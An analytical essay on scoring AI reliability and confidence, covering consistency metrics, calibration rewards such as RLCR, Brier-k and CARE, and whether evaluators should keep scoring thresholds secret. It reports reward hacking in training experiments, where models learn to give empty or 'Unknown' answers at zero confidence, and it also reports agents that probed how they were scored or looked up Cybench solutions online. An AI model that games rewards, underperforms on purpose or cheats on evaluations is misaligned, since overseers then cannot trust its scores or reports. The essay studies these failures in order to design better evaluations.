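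A smaller multiple doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system always scores at least 60 and gains d extra points with probability q. Its mean rises by qd, and its standard deviation is d√(q(1 − q)). If the multiple is m, the extra points lower the penalized score whenever

q < m²/(1 + m²).

With a multiple of 1.5, this happens when the improvement appears in fewer than 69% of runs, and with a multiple of 0.1, it still happens below about 1%.

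The same fault appears if an evaluator applies the penalty to single questions, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right on 60% of attempts has a standard deviation of 0.49 and a penalized score of about −0.13, which is lower than the zero a model gets for always being wrong.

An all-attempts score avoids this fault, because turning a failure into a success can never lower it. Suppose model A answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly on every run. Model B also answers those 60 correctly on every run, and on half its runs it gets the other 40 right too. Over five attempts, A scores 60 and B averages 61.25, so B's better runs earn it little credit but don't lower its score.

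### Rewarding consistent failure

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has no run-to-run variance, so a measure of consistency alone rates it as perfect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately use such a measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They calculate outcome consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded.

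| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | Success on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent's outcome consistency on a task therefore falls from 1 to 0.36 when it goes from never completing the task to completing it once in five runs. In the study's online results, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another agent completes 71.1% of tasks but has a lower consistency, 0.71.

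Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably at the same overall rate. This is a good argument, since a company can give the tasks the agent always fails to a person. But the company also needs to know how many tasks the agent fails, which consistency doesn't measure.

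Their overall reliability score also leaves out accuracy. It averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and a reversed Brier score for the agent's confidence. An agent could therefore score close to 1 by always completing one easy task in the same way, doing nothing on the others, and reporting 100% confidence on the first and 0% on the rest. There is no sign that any of the agents did this, and the tracker's separate accuracy column would make such an agent easy to spot.

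The study's main finding is that reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The formula may explain part of the slow improvement in reliability, because outcome consistency falls when agents begin to succeed sometimes at tasks they used to fail every time.

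The study's measure of robustness to rewording has a similar weakness. It divides accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that is right 20% of the time on both gets a perfect score, while one that falls from 90% to 80% gets 0.89. An all-wordings score would not reward the weaker agent, because it counts only correct answers.

### A benchmark that requires sixteen right answers

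*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines the all-attempts and all-wordings rules. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or images, and sometimes a different answer.

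Each of 18 models answered every question six times. For each question, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four of the six runs, picked at random, are all correct. This is 1 if all six runs were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and zero otherwise. They multiply the results for the four questions in each family, then average over the families. The final score is therefore the average chance that all 16 answers picked from a family are correct. A single wrong answer in a family's 24 runs cuts that family's score from 1 to 1/3.

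| Model | One try | Same question, four out of four | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

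The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try but averaged 86% on whole families. The stricter rule also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on whole families.

Answers that change between runs account for very little of the drop in the best model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, a difference of 0.4 points. Its score falls to 92.4% mainly because each family requires correct answers to four different questions. Kelly and colleagues emphasize a larger gap of 7.6 points between the family score and the chance of at least one right answer in 16 tries, but a model can get full marks on the 16-try measure by solving only one of the four questions. Changing answers matter much more for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which got 83.6%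 of questions right at least once in four tries but only 52.6% right every time.

On average across the models, about half of the lost family score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it got right on some runs and wrong on others. Some variants may also be harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the models made few errors on the other three questions.

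The all-attempts rule is also sensitive to other kinds of rare failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. People might do badly under this rule too. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and someone with a 90.8% chance of being right on each of 16 independent attempts would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on repeated attempts or on the variants.

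The benchmark doesn't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because its designers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong.

### Repeats that are too similar

Repeated runs measure variance only if the system generates a new answer each time. If a provider stores a model's first reply and returns it whenever the question is repeated, every run gives the same result. Any deduction for variance disappears, and the all-attempts score rises to the accuracy of a single try. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the all-attempts score over four tries would rise from 52.6% to about 68.7% with no improvement in the model.

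Developers can also reduce variance by setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever they could, but caution that it may overstate reliability when an agent needs some randomness to perform best.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether removing this randomness makes agents more dependable. The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks that each of three smaller models completed in all three runs.

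| Model | Normal settings | Randomness removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |

Two models improved and one got worse. For all three, the number of tasks completed on every attempt was still lower than the average number completed on a single attempt, so their results still varied between attempts.

Oliveira's retests repeat the same prompts. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 3 27B, gave identical outputs across 40 repeats. In a separate check of 120 repeats on systems whose outputs vary, the test-retest correlation was 0.929. Oliveira describes these results as evidence of stable code, but acknowledges that they don't show whether a different set of questions would give the same result.

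But Oliveira also uses the identical repeats to reject measurement noise as an explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash's flat confidence. The repeats can rule out random variation in the answers to those prompts, but not the possibility that the flat confidence is due to the particular twelve questions. Oliveira acknowledges this elsewhere, saying that the finding would be in doubt if Flash varied its confidence on other facts.

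### Designing a useful retest

A retest should vary whatever is likely to vary in normal use. It can use new questions of the same kind, different wording or a slightly different environment, with stored replies turned off and the model on its usual settings. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

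Evaluators should also check that the task is clear. After Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grading program would check, the GPT-5 agent's score for succeeding in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of its apparent unreliability had come from vague instructions.

A few successful repeats are weak evidence about any one task. An agent with a 90% success rate passes five attempts in a row 59% of the time, so five successes can't show that an agent's success rate is above 90%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row. A benchmark with many tasks can use fewer runs on each if it reports only the average success rate across tasks.

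Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare two versions of an agent by counting the tasks that only one version completes in every run. If the new version gains b such tasks and loses c, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). With 30 gained and 10 lost, the statistic is 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Counting losses separately shows regressions that could be missed if the average score rose.

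*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately. Evaluators should also fix the number of runs in advance and publish every result. Otherwise, a developer could run a system twenty times and submit only five high scores that are close together, which would raise the mean and avoid the variance penalty.

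## What happens when models are trained on the score

Evaluators usually apply a scoring rule to finished models, whose developers may never have seen the formula. Training a model on the score is a harder test of the rule. If a few of the model's responses happen to use a degenerate strategy that raises the score, reinforcement learning tends to make that strategy common, whether or not anyone intended it.

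The standard reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The trained model got 63.0% of the questions right, with a Brier loss of 0.37, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have had the same Brier loss, ECE and AUROC.

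### Adding the Brier score to the reward

An alternative is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the model states a confidence c with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. A right answer gets 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one gets −c².

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. The model gains p points on average for correctness and loses the expected Brier loss, (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The difference is

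p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The model does best by reporting c = p, which gives an expected score of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, which is less than the expected score of an honest attempt with any chance of success.

Damani and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two passages needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model had more of the necessary information for some questions than for others. The table compares RLCR with the standard reward and with a method that uses more compute, in which a second model predicts whether the first model's answers are right.

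| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about 1 point and removed most of the calibration error. The model's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, which it could not have achieved by always reporting its average accuracy. It used the whole confidence scale, although the reward gave no bonus for variety.

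Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than changing the prompt did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. Results from a single dataset can also mislead. The correctness-only model reported 85% to 100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where all the models happened to get about 90% of the questions right.

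### When failing on purpose pays

Damani and colleagues also tried the Brier score alone as a reward, starting from the model they had already trained for accuracy. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it a perfect Brier loss and a perfect ECE. Applying the reward only to the part of the response about confidence prevented this, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08.

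A correctness bonus protects against this strategy only if it outweighs the loss a model avoids by giving an answer it knows is wrong. With the Brier score, a bonus of 1 point is enough, because the loss on any answer is at most 1. The logarithmic score has no such limit. On a question with a 50% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.5 points for correctness on average and loses 0.69, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence loses nothing. A larger bonus lowers the chance of success at which an honest attempt breaks even, but a deliberately wrong answer will always score better on some very hard questions.

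Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game to test whether training would teach a model this strategy. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next draw. The instructions also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic reward, the model gave that answer almost every time and its accuracy was zero. When trained with RLCR, it guessed correctly 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

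The strategy was easy to find in the game because the prompt described it. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward produced 59.5% accuracy and no sign of deliberate failure. So a model doesn't always learn to exploit a flawed reward, at least within one training run.

Accuracy can also fall for a more ordinary reason. One version of RLCR, trained on math after a short round of imitation, answered only 43.8% of questions correctly in other subjects. It often reasoned its way to the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%.

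### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues generalize RLCR by letting the bonus for correctness depend on confidence. A right answer with confidence c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Proper scoring: the expected reward is highest when the model reports its true probability of being right.
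- Best effort: when the model reports honestly, its expected reward rises with its probability of being right.

The second condition provably implies the first. Proper scores such as the Brier and logarithmic scores fail the third condition when used alone.

To check this, a developer who already has a proper scheme only needs to confirm that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is cf(c) + (1 − c)g(c). In a proper scheme, its slope is f(c) − g(c), the advantage of being right at that confidence. Since f rises and g falls as confidence increases, this advantage is smallest at zero confidence.

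Suppose a developer cares more about calibration and multiplies RLCR's Brier penalty by k. Tan and colleagues call this scheme Brier-k. A right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc², so the expected reward for honest confidence is

c − kc(1 − c) = c(1 − k(1 − c)).

When k is 1, this is RLCR's c². When k is 2, it is c(2c − 1), which is negative whenever c is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero scores about 0, so it scores higher than an honest attempt on every question the model is more likely to get wrong than right. The problem also shows up in the quick check, where a right answer at zero confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0.

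The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. Giving up earns about 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier-1 (RLCR) | Brier-2 | Logarithmic score with 1-point bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

In general, giving up pays under Brier-k when the chance of success is below 1 − 1/k. With k at 4, that is 75%.

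A model can also partially hack the reward and stay calibrated. Under Brier-2, a model with a 25% chance of being right can answer seriously 40% of the time, write gibberish otherwise, and always report 10% confidence. Its expected reward rises from −0.125 to −0.08. It is right 10% of the time, as reported, so a developer who checked only calibration would not notice the hacking.

### Testing hackable rewards

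Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model from the same family, with different rewards. They modified HotpotQA by removing two passages from each question, which makes a question harder if its answer depends on a missing passage. The table shows accuracy by difficulty after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
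| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score with 1-point bonus | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Training on Brier-1 did not clearly reduce accuracy. Training on Brier-2 cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones, which is consistent with the model giving up mainly on questions it is unlikely to get right. Late in training, the model answered some questions with just "Unknown" and zero confidence.

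The damage depended heavily on the data. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, Brier-2 reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. On BigMath, another math set, accuracy on hard problems was 31.9% with Brier-2 and 32.3% with the correctness-only reward, even though giving up should have earned more reward on many of them. A developer who tried Brier-2 only on BigMath could have concluded that it was safe. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when hacking appears.

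Part of the reason may be that right answers still score best under Brier-2. If a model has a 40% chance of being right and reports 40% confidence, a right answer scores 0.28, a wrong answer scores -0.32, and "Unknown" scores 0. Training therefore pushes the model both to answer correctly and to answer "Unknown", and the outcome may depend on which is easier to learn.

The logarithmic score can be made safe in practice by giving it less weight. The experiments converted each whole-number confidence report into a probability no lower than 1 in 202, which limited the penalty. With the logarithmic term multiplied by about 0.19, giving up no longer earned the model a higher reward at any confidence it could report, and accuracy on the modified HotpotQA stayed within half a point of the correctness-only results.

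Meeting the three conditions removes the incentive to fail, but it doesn't guarantee that training will go well. A model trained with one non-hackable scheme, the Brier-log hybrid, got 22.6% of medium DeepMath problems right, compared with 39.4% for a model trained with the correctness-only reward.

Tan and colleagues also warn that selective hacking is easy to miss if overall accuracy rises during training. They make it visible by reporting accuracy separately for easy and hard questions.

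Brier-2 would suit developers who want the model to say "Unknown" when its chance of being correct is below one half. But a model that stops attempting hard questions also stops learning from them, a concern Damani and colleagues raise about rewards for abstaining. They trained a model with half a point for each abstention, and it kept an accuracy of 62.1% when told to answer everything, but its ECE was 0.31. The reward taught it only whether its chance of being correct was above or below one threshold.

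### Averaging over abstention thresholds

Using many thresholds solves that last problem and provides a general way to build safe rewards. The earlier rule for abstaining penalizes a wrong answer by t/(1 − t). The program now applies that rule using the model's stated confidence c, rather than having the model choose between answering and abstaining. It counts the model as answering at every threshold t below c and as abstaining at every threshold above c, then averages the results.

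If w(t) is the weight given to each threshold, the rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt.

A model that reports its true probability answers at exactly the thresholds where answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, so honest reporting is best at every threshold and therefore on average. A model with zero confidence abstains everywhere and scores 0 whether it is right or wrong, so the scheme passes the quick check. Tan and colleagues prove that any choice of weights gives a non-hackable scheme, provided that no weight is negative and the integrals are finite. They also prove the converse, that every non-hackable scheme is such an average plus two fixed amounts, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, where the amount for right answers is at least as large. Brier-2 breaks this rule because its fixed amount for right answers is −1.

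RLCR is the case where w(t) = 2(1 − t), which gives low thresholds more weight. Equal weights give the Brier-log hybrid, where a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). The hybrid penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points under the hybrid, compared with 0.98 under RLCR.

Developers can therefore use the weights to choose whether overconfidence or underconfidence is penalized more. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, reporting either 90% or 50% lowers the average score by 0.04 points. Under the hybrid, reporting 90% lowers it by 0.13 and reporting 50% by 0.05. In most of the experiments, schemes that penalize overconfidence more produced less confident models.

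In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems and then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is encouraging evidence that calibration can transfer to a new subject, but a model that is usually wrong can get a low calibration error just by reporting low confidence on every question.

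### Rewarding varied confidence

Models trained with RLCR can still report too few distinct confidence values to be useful. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) found that on math problems, these models reported almost only round values such as 0.8 and 0.9. This gives users few thresholds to choose from when deciding which answers to accept and which to check.

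Their main measure is coverage at risk, the largest share of answers a user can accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping the error rate among accepted answers within a limit. In the ten-question quiz, Ben's coverage at 5% risk is 50%, because his five answers at 100% confidence are all correct. Ada's is zero, because her answers all have the same confidence, so a user must accept either all of them, with a 40% error rate, or none.

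Ties can make this measure change abruptly. If 300 answers share the highest confidence and 6% of them are wrong, a user with a 5% error limit can accept none of them, but a user with a 10% limit can accept them all.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach propose a training method called CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation). It keeps rewards for correctness and low Brier loss and adds three more. The first is a coverage reward. CARE pools 384 responses to 12 questions, ranks them by confidence, and finds the cutoff that gives the most coverage at each of seven risk limits from 0% to 25%. A response earns the square of the distance between its confidence and the cutoff if it is right and above the cutoff, or wrong and below it. Otherwise, it loses that amount. With a cutoff of 0.5, a right answer at 0.7 earns 0.04 and a right answer at 0.3 loses 0.04.

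The other two pay for variety and don't use the answer key, like the spread penalties in benchmarks. The entropy reward divides the confidence scale into B equal bins and pays more for reports in less crowded ones:

entropy reward = max(−1, 1 − B × share of responses in the same bin).

CARE uses 100 bins, so a bin with 1% of the responses earns 0, and one with 2% or more earns −1. (The program then squares the result and keeps its sign.) The uniqueness reward looks at individual values:

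uniqueness reward = 1 − 2 × (share of responses within 0.01 of the same confidence).

It is close to 1 for a value that no other response is near and −1 if every response has the same value.

On average, RLCR's reward is highest when the model's confidence equals the true probability that its answer is right. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that rewards of this kind push confidence toward 0 and 1, but that is true only of the reward for one response once the outcome is known. Their own coverage reward has more of this problem. With a fixed cutoff, its expected value is highest at 100% confidence for any answer more likely right than wrong, and at 0% for any other. The variety rewards may be needed partly to counteract this push toward the extremes.

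On three math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B had 73.1% accuracy whether it was trained with RLCR or CARE, but its coverage at 5% risk was 0.8% with RLCR and 42.4% with CARE. The method that uses a second model to judge the answers reached 33.6% coverage at the same risk limit. The gap between RLCR and CARE narrowed at higher limits. At 10% risk, coverage was 32.9% with RLCR and 52.9% with CARE, and at 30% the two were almost equal.

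CARE also improved two measures that are less sensitive to a single limit. AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.84, and AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, fell from 19.3% to 12.5%. AURC is roughly the average error rate as a user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident, so lower is better. But CARE's ECE was worse than RLCR's, 12.5 points compared with 8.7, even after both were adjusted on separate data, so CARE's confidence scores are better for ranking answers than for reading as probabilities.

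### How much the variety rewards contribute

To find out which parts mattered, Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed them one at a time. The models below all trained on math.

| Reward | Coverage at 5% risk, math | AURC, math | AURC, other subjects | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.8% | 19.3% | 38.7% | 56.6% |
| Full CARE | 42.4% | 12.5% | 37.7% | 53.6% |
| CARE without uniqueness | 30.2% | 13.2% | 33.5% | 59.7% |
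| CARE without entropy | 20.1% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 60.2% |
| CARE without the coverage reward | 16.3% | 19.3% | 41.5% | 55.7% |

On math, both variety rewards helped when used alongside the coverage reward. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because the results have no error bars and coverage at 5% risk is unstable. Pooling 2,304 responses instead of 384 lowered that coverage from 42.4% to 28.7%, while AURC rose by less than a point.

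Outside math, AURC was better when either variety reward was removed. Much of that difference probably comes from accuracy, which was about 6 points higher in both cases. A model that makes fewer errors has a lower AURC even if its confidence is no better. No run removed both variety rewards, so the experiment can't show how the coverage reward would do without them.

Without the coverage reward, the variety rewards raised coverage at 5% risk from RLCR's 0.8% to 16.3% but left AURC at 19.3%. Arbitrary variation in confidence could account for some of that rise. Suppose 100 answers have the same confidence and 10 are wrong. Coverage at zero risk is then 0%. If the model adds random decimals to its confidence, a user who accepts answers from most to least confident will accept about 8 right answers on average before the first error, so coverage rises to about 8% with no new information. The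 rise comes from choosing the cutoff after the answers have been graded. An evaluator can prevent it by choosing the cutoff on one set of questions and measuring coverage and errors on another.

Random decimals can't explain the full method's gains in AUROC and AURC, which appeared only when the model learned from the coverage reward which answers should get higher numbers. Rewarding variety helped alongside the coverage reward but did little by itself.

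Rodriguez and Rohrbach report that careless increases in the coverage reward can still teach a model to give terrible answers with zero confidence. At zero confidence, CARE's correctness reward gives a right answer an advantage of 0.5 points over a wrong one. The Brier term reduces that advantage by 0.1 and the coverage reward reduces it by up to 0.2, leaving at least 0.2. If a developer doubles the weight on coverage and the cutoffs are close to 1, the advantage disappears.

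## Publishing the scoring code or keeping parts secret

A developer who knows how an evaluator scores confidence can train a model to score well, so some evaluators keep part of the scoring secret. Oliveira left the exact penalty thresholds out of the Metacognitive Probe paper to make them harder to exploit in future training, and plans to draw new ones at random for the next round.

### What to disclose, to whom and when

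A confidence test consists of a scoring formula, the formula's thresholds and weights, a set of questions, and an answer key. The evaluator can publish or withhold each part separately, and can choose who sees it and when. The evaluator can include a part in the model's prompt, share it with developers before they submit a model, or release it to the public, either from the start or only after freezing the results.

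Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics disclose to the model the penalty for an error but not the answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need a full account of their own system's faults.

Disclosure after the freeze can't affect the frozen scores, but it can affect the next round. It therefore works for thresholds that change every round, but not for an answer key that the evaluator wants to reuse.

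### Oliveira's embargo

The embargo is based on the assumption that someone might train a model on the score, which is reasonable because Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both saw models learn to exploit badly designed rewards. Models may also look for the scoring details themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation tried to learn how they were being scored.

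The thresholds are also easy to find, which weakens the case for the embargo. According to Oliveira, they are in the released scoring code. The paper itself gives the formula, lists candidate values and places the current thresholds at the middle of the range it tests. It is also inconsistent about whether the released result files reveal the thresholds. According to one passage, the files leave them out, but according to another, the files record the size of each model's penalties, from which a reader could work out the thresholds.

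Secrecy would do little even if nothing leaked, because a developer can avoid the penalties without knowing the exact thresholds. Suppose a model answers all 12 questions correctly and reports 100 confidence on eleven of them. The table shows what confidence it can report on the remaining one to avoid both penalties, depending on what the developer knows. The figures apply Oliveira's formula but don't come from the paper.

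| What the developer knows | Confidence on one answer | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The thresholds are 8 for σ and 48 for range | 52 | 1.9 |
| The thresholds are 10 and 50 | 50 | 2.1 |
| Only the list of candidates | 48 | 2.3 |
| Only the formula | 0 | 8.3 |

A report of 48 is low enough to satisfy all nine candidate pairs, including the strictest, 12 and 52. The developer loses at most a third of a point by not knowing which pair applies, and avoids penalties worth 30 points. A developer who knew only the formula could report 0 on one answer, which satisfies any range threshold and any σ threshold up to 27.

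Oliveira released the questions and answer keys along with the code. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had memorized the twelve answers in the form the grader expects, its score before penalties would have risen from 66.6 to almost 100. The embargoed information is worth about a third of a point, far less than the 33 points available from the published answers.

### Drawing the thresholds at random

For the next round, Oliveira plans to draw one of the nine candidate pairs at random, lock it before scoring, and disclose it after the freeze. This would address a weakness of the first round, in which Oliveira chose the thresholds after seeing the results and so had more room to pick convenient values.

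Keeping the draw secret doesn't make the penalty harder to avoid, since a single report of 48 avoids it under every possible draw. It also doesn't make honesty the best strategy, because a developer who doesn't know the draw can train on the average penalty over all nine pairs. That average still depends only on the reported confidences, so the earlier proof applies and the average will reward some false reports.

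The draw of thresholds can affect an honest model more than one that games the score. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would lose points for flatness only if the draw set σ_T at 12. The same answers could therefore get different scores in different rounds. *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises scoring all the models being compared by the same criteria. An evaluator who changes thresholds can follow this advice by rescoring the old answers each time.

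### Hashes, commitments and public randomness

Oliveira plans to make the draw by applying SHA-256, a standard hash function, to the date and the name of the testing cycle. A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. A program could then choose one of the nine pairs by, for example, dividing the number by nine and using the remainder.

Anyone who knows the date, the cycle name and the program can repeat the calculation. If an evaluator announces that the "2026-Q3" cycle will use the date September 1, the thresholds are no longer secret.

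An evaluator who controls the date can also steer the result. If the draw has nine equally likely outcomes, an evaluator who can choose among 14 dates has an 81% chance of finding one that gives a particular pair, and a 97% chance with 30 dates. A random draw is meant to rule this out, though there is no sign that Oliveira intends to do it.

A cryptographic commitment would keep the thresholds secret and still let outsiders check them later:

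1. Before testing, the evaluator chooses the thresholds and generates a long random number.
2. The evaluator hashes the two together and publishes only the hash.
3. After the freeze, the evaluator publishes the thresholds and the random number.
4. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches.

The random number is essential because if the evaluator hashed only "10, 50", an outsider could hash all nine possible pairs and see which one matched.

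A commitment shows that the evaluator didn't change the thresholds after seeing the results, but not that the evaluator chose them at random. Public randomness can show both. The evaluator announces a rule for turning the numbers of a particular lottery into thresholds, collects all the models' answers, and waits for the draw. Nobody can predict or influence the thresholds, and the evaluator has no secret to protect.

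Keeping the thresholds secret works for a spread penalty because the evaluator needs them only to calculate the score. Secrecy wouldn't work for an open rubric, where the evaluator has to give the model the penalty before it decides whether to answer.

### When uncertainty about the rules helps

Economists have studied when hiding the details of an incentive scheme reduces gaming. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier, while the employer doesn't. The worker is tempted to concentrate on the easier task, but an opaque scheme leaves the worker unsure which task will earn more.

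For example, suppose an employer wants a worker to divide ten hours between two tasks. If both pay $50 an hour, the worker earns $500 with any split, and can spend all ten hours on the easier task. Now suppose only one task pays, at $100 an hour, and the employer chooses it by tossing a coin after the work is done. A worker who spends all ten hours on one task earns either $1,000 or nothing, while one who divides the time equally is sure of $500. Both choices average $500, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to do both tasks.

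Ederer and colleagues find that opacity reduces this kind of gaming but exposes the worker to more risk, and that in some settings it works better than any transparent scheme. Opacity works because effort spent on one task leaves less for the other. Oliveira's thresholds don't create such a conflict, because a report that satisfies the strictest pair of thresholds also satisfies the others.

Risk aversion is also absent when a model learns directly from the score, because reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward. A developer with a product launch at stake may well be risk-averse, but can remove the risk here by giving up about 2 points.

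Hiding which questions will appear is more promising. Suppose a benchmark covers 50 subjects and the evaluator picks ten of them at random after developers have submitted their models. A developer who prepared for only ten subjects would have prepared, on average, for two of the ten tested. Preparing for all 50 would take far more work, but much of that work would improve the model in ways the benchmark is meant to measure. Random selection works even if the developer is indifferent to risk.

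Secrecy also can't fully protect a measure once a lot depends on it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who each have a natural action, which they would take if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can exaggerate it. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. A σ of 14 may reflect real differences in a model's confidence on a test that no developer has adapted to, but if a contract depends on the score, the same σ may show only that the developer understood the formula. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to additional observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers.

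In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg call blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming overblown. They ask how closely a measure is tied to what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether those changes lead to wrong decisions. σ does badly on all three counts, because a model can raise it at random and overtake one whose confidence is more useful. The Brier score does much better because it is proper, so knowing the formula doesn't help a model cheat once it has chosen its answers.

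### Hidden answers

Keeping the answers secret has a more obvious benefit, since agents can't look them up. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in late 2025, describe a search of the center's past evaluations for cheating by AI agents. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, some agents searched the internet for solutions. In at least 0.3% of runs, the agent succeeded by cheating.

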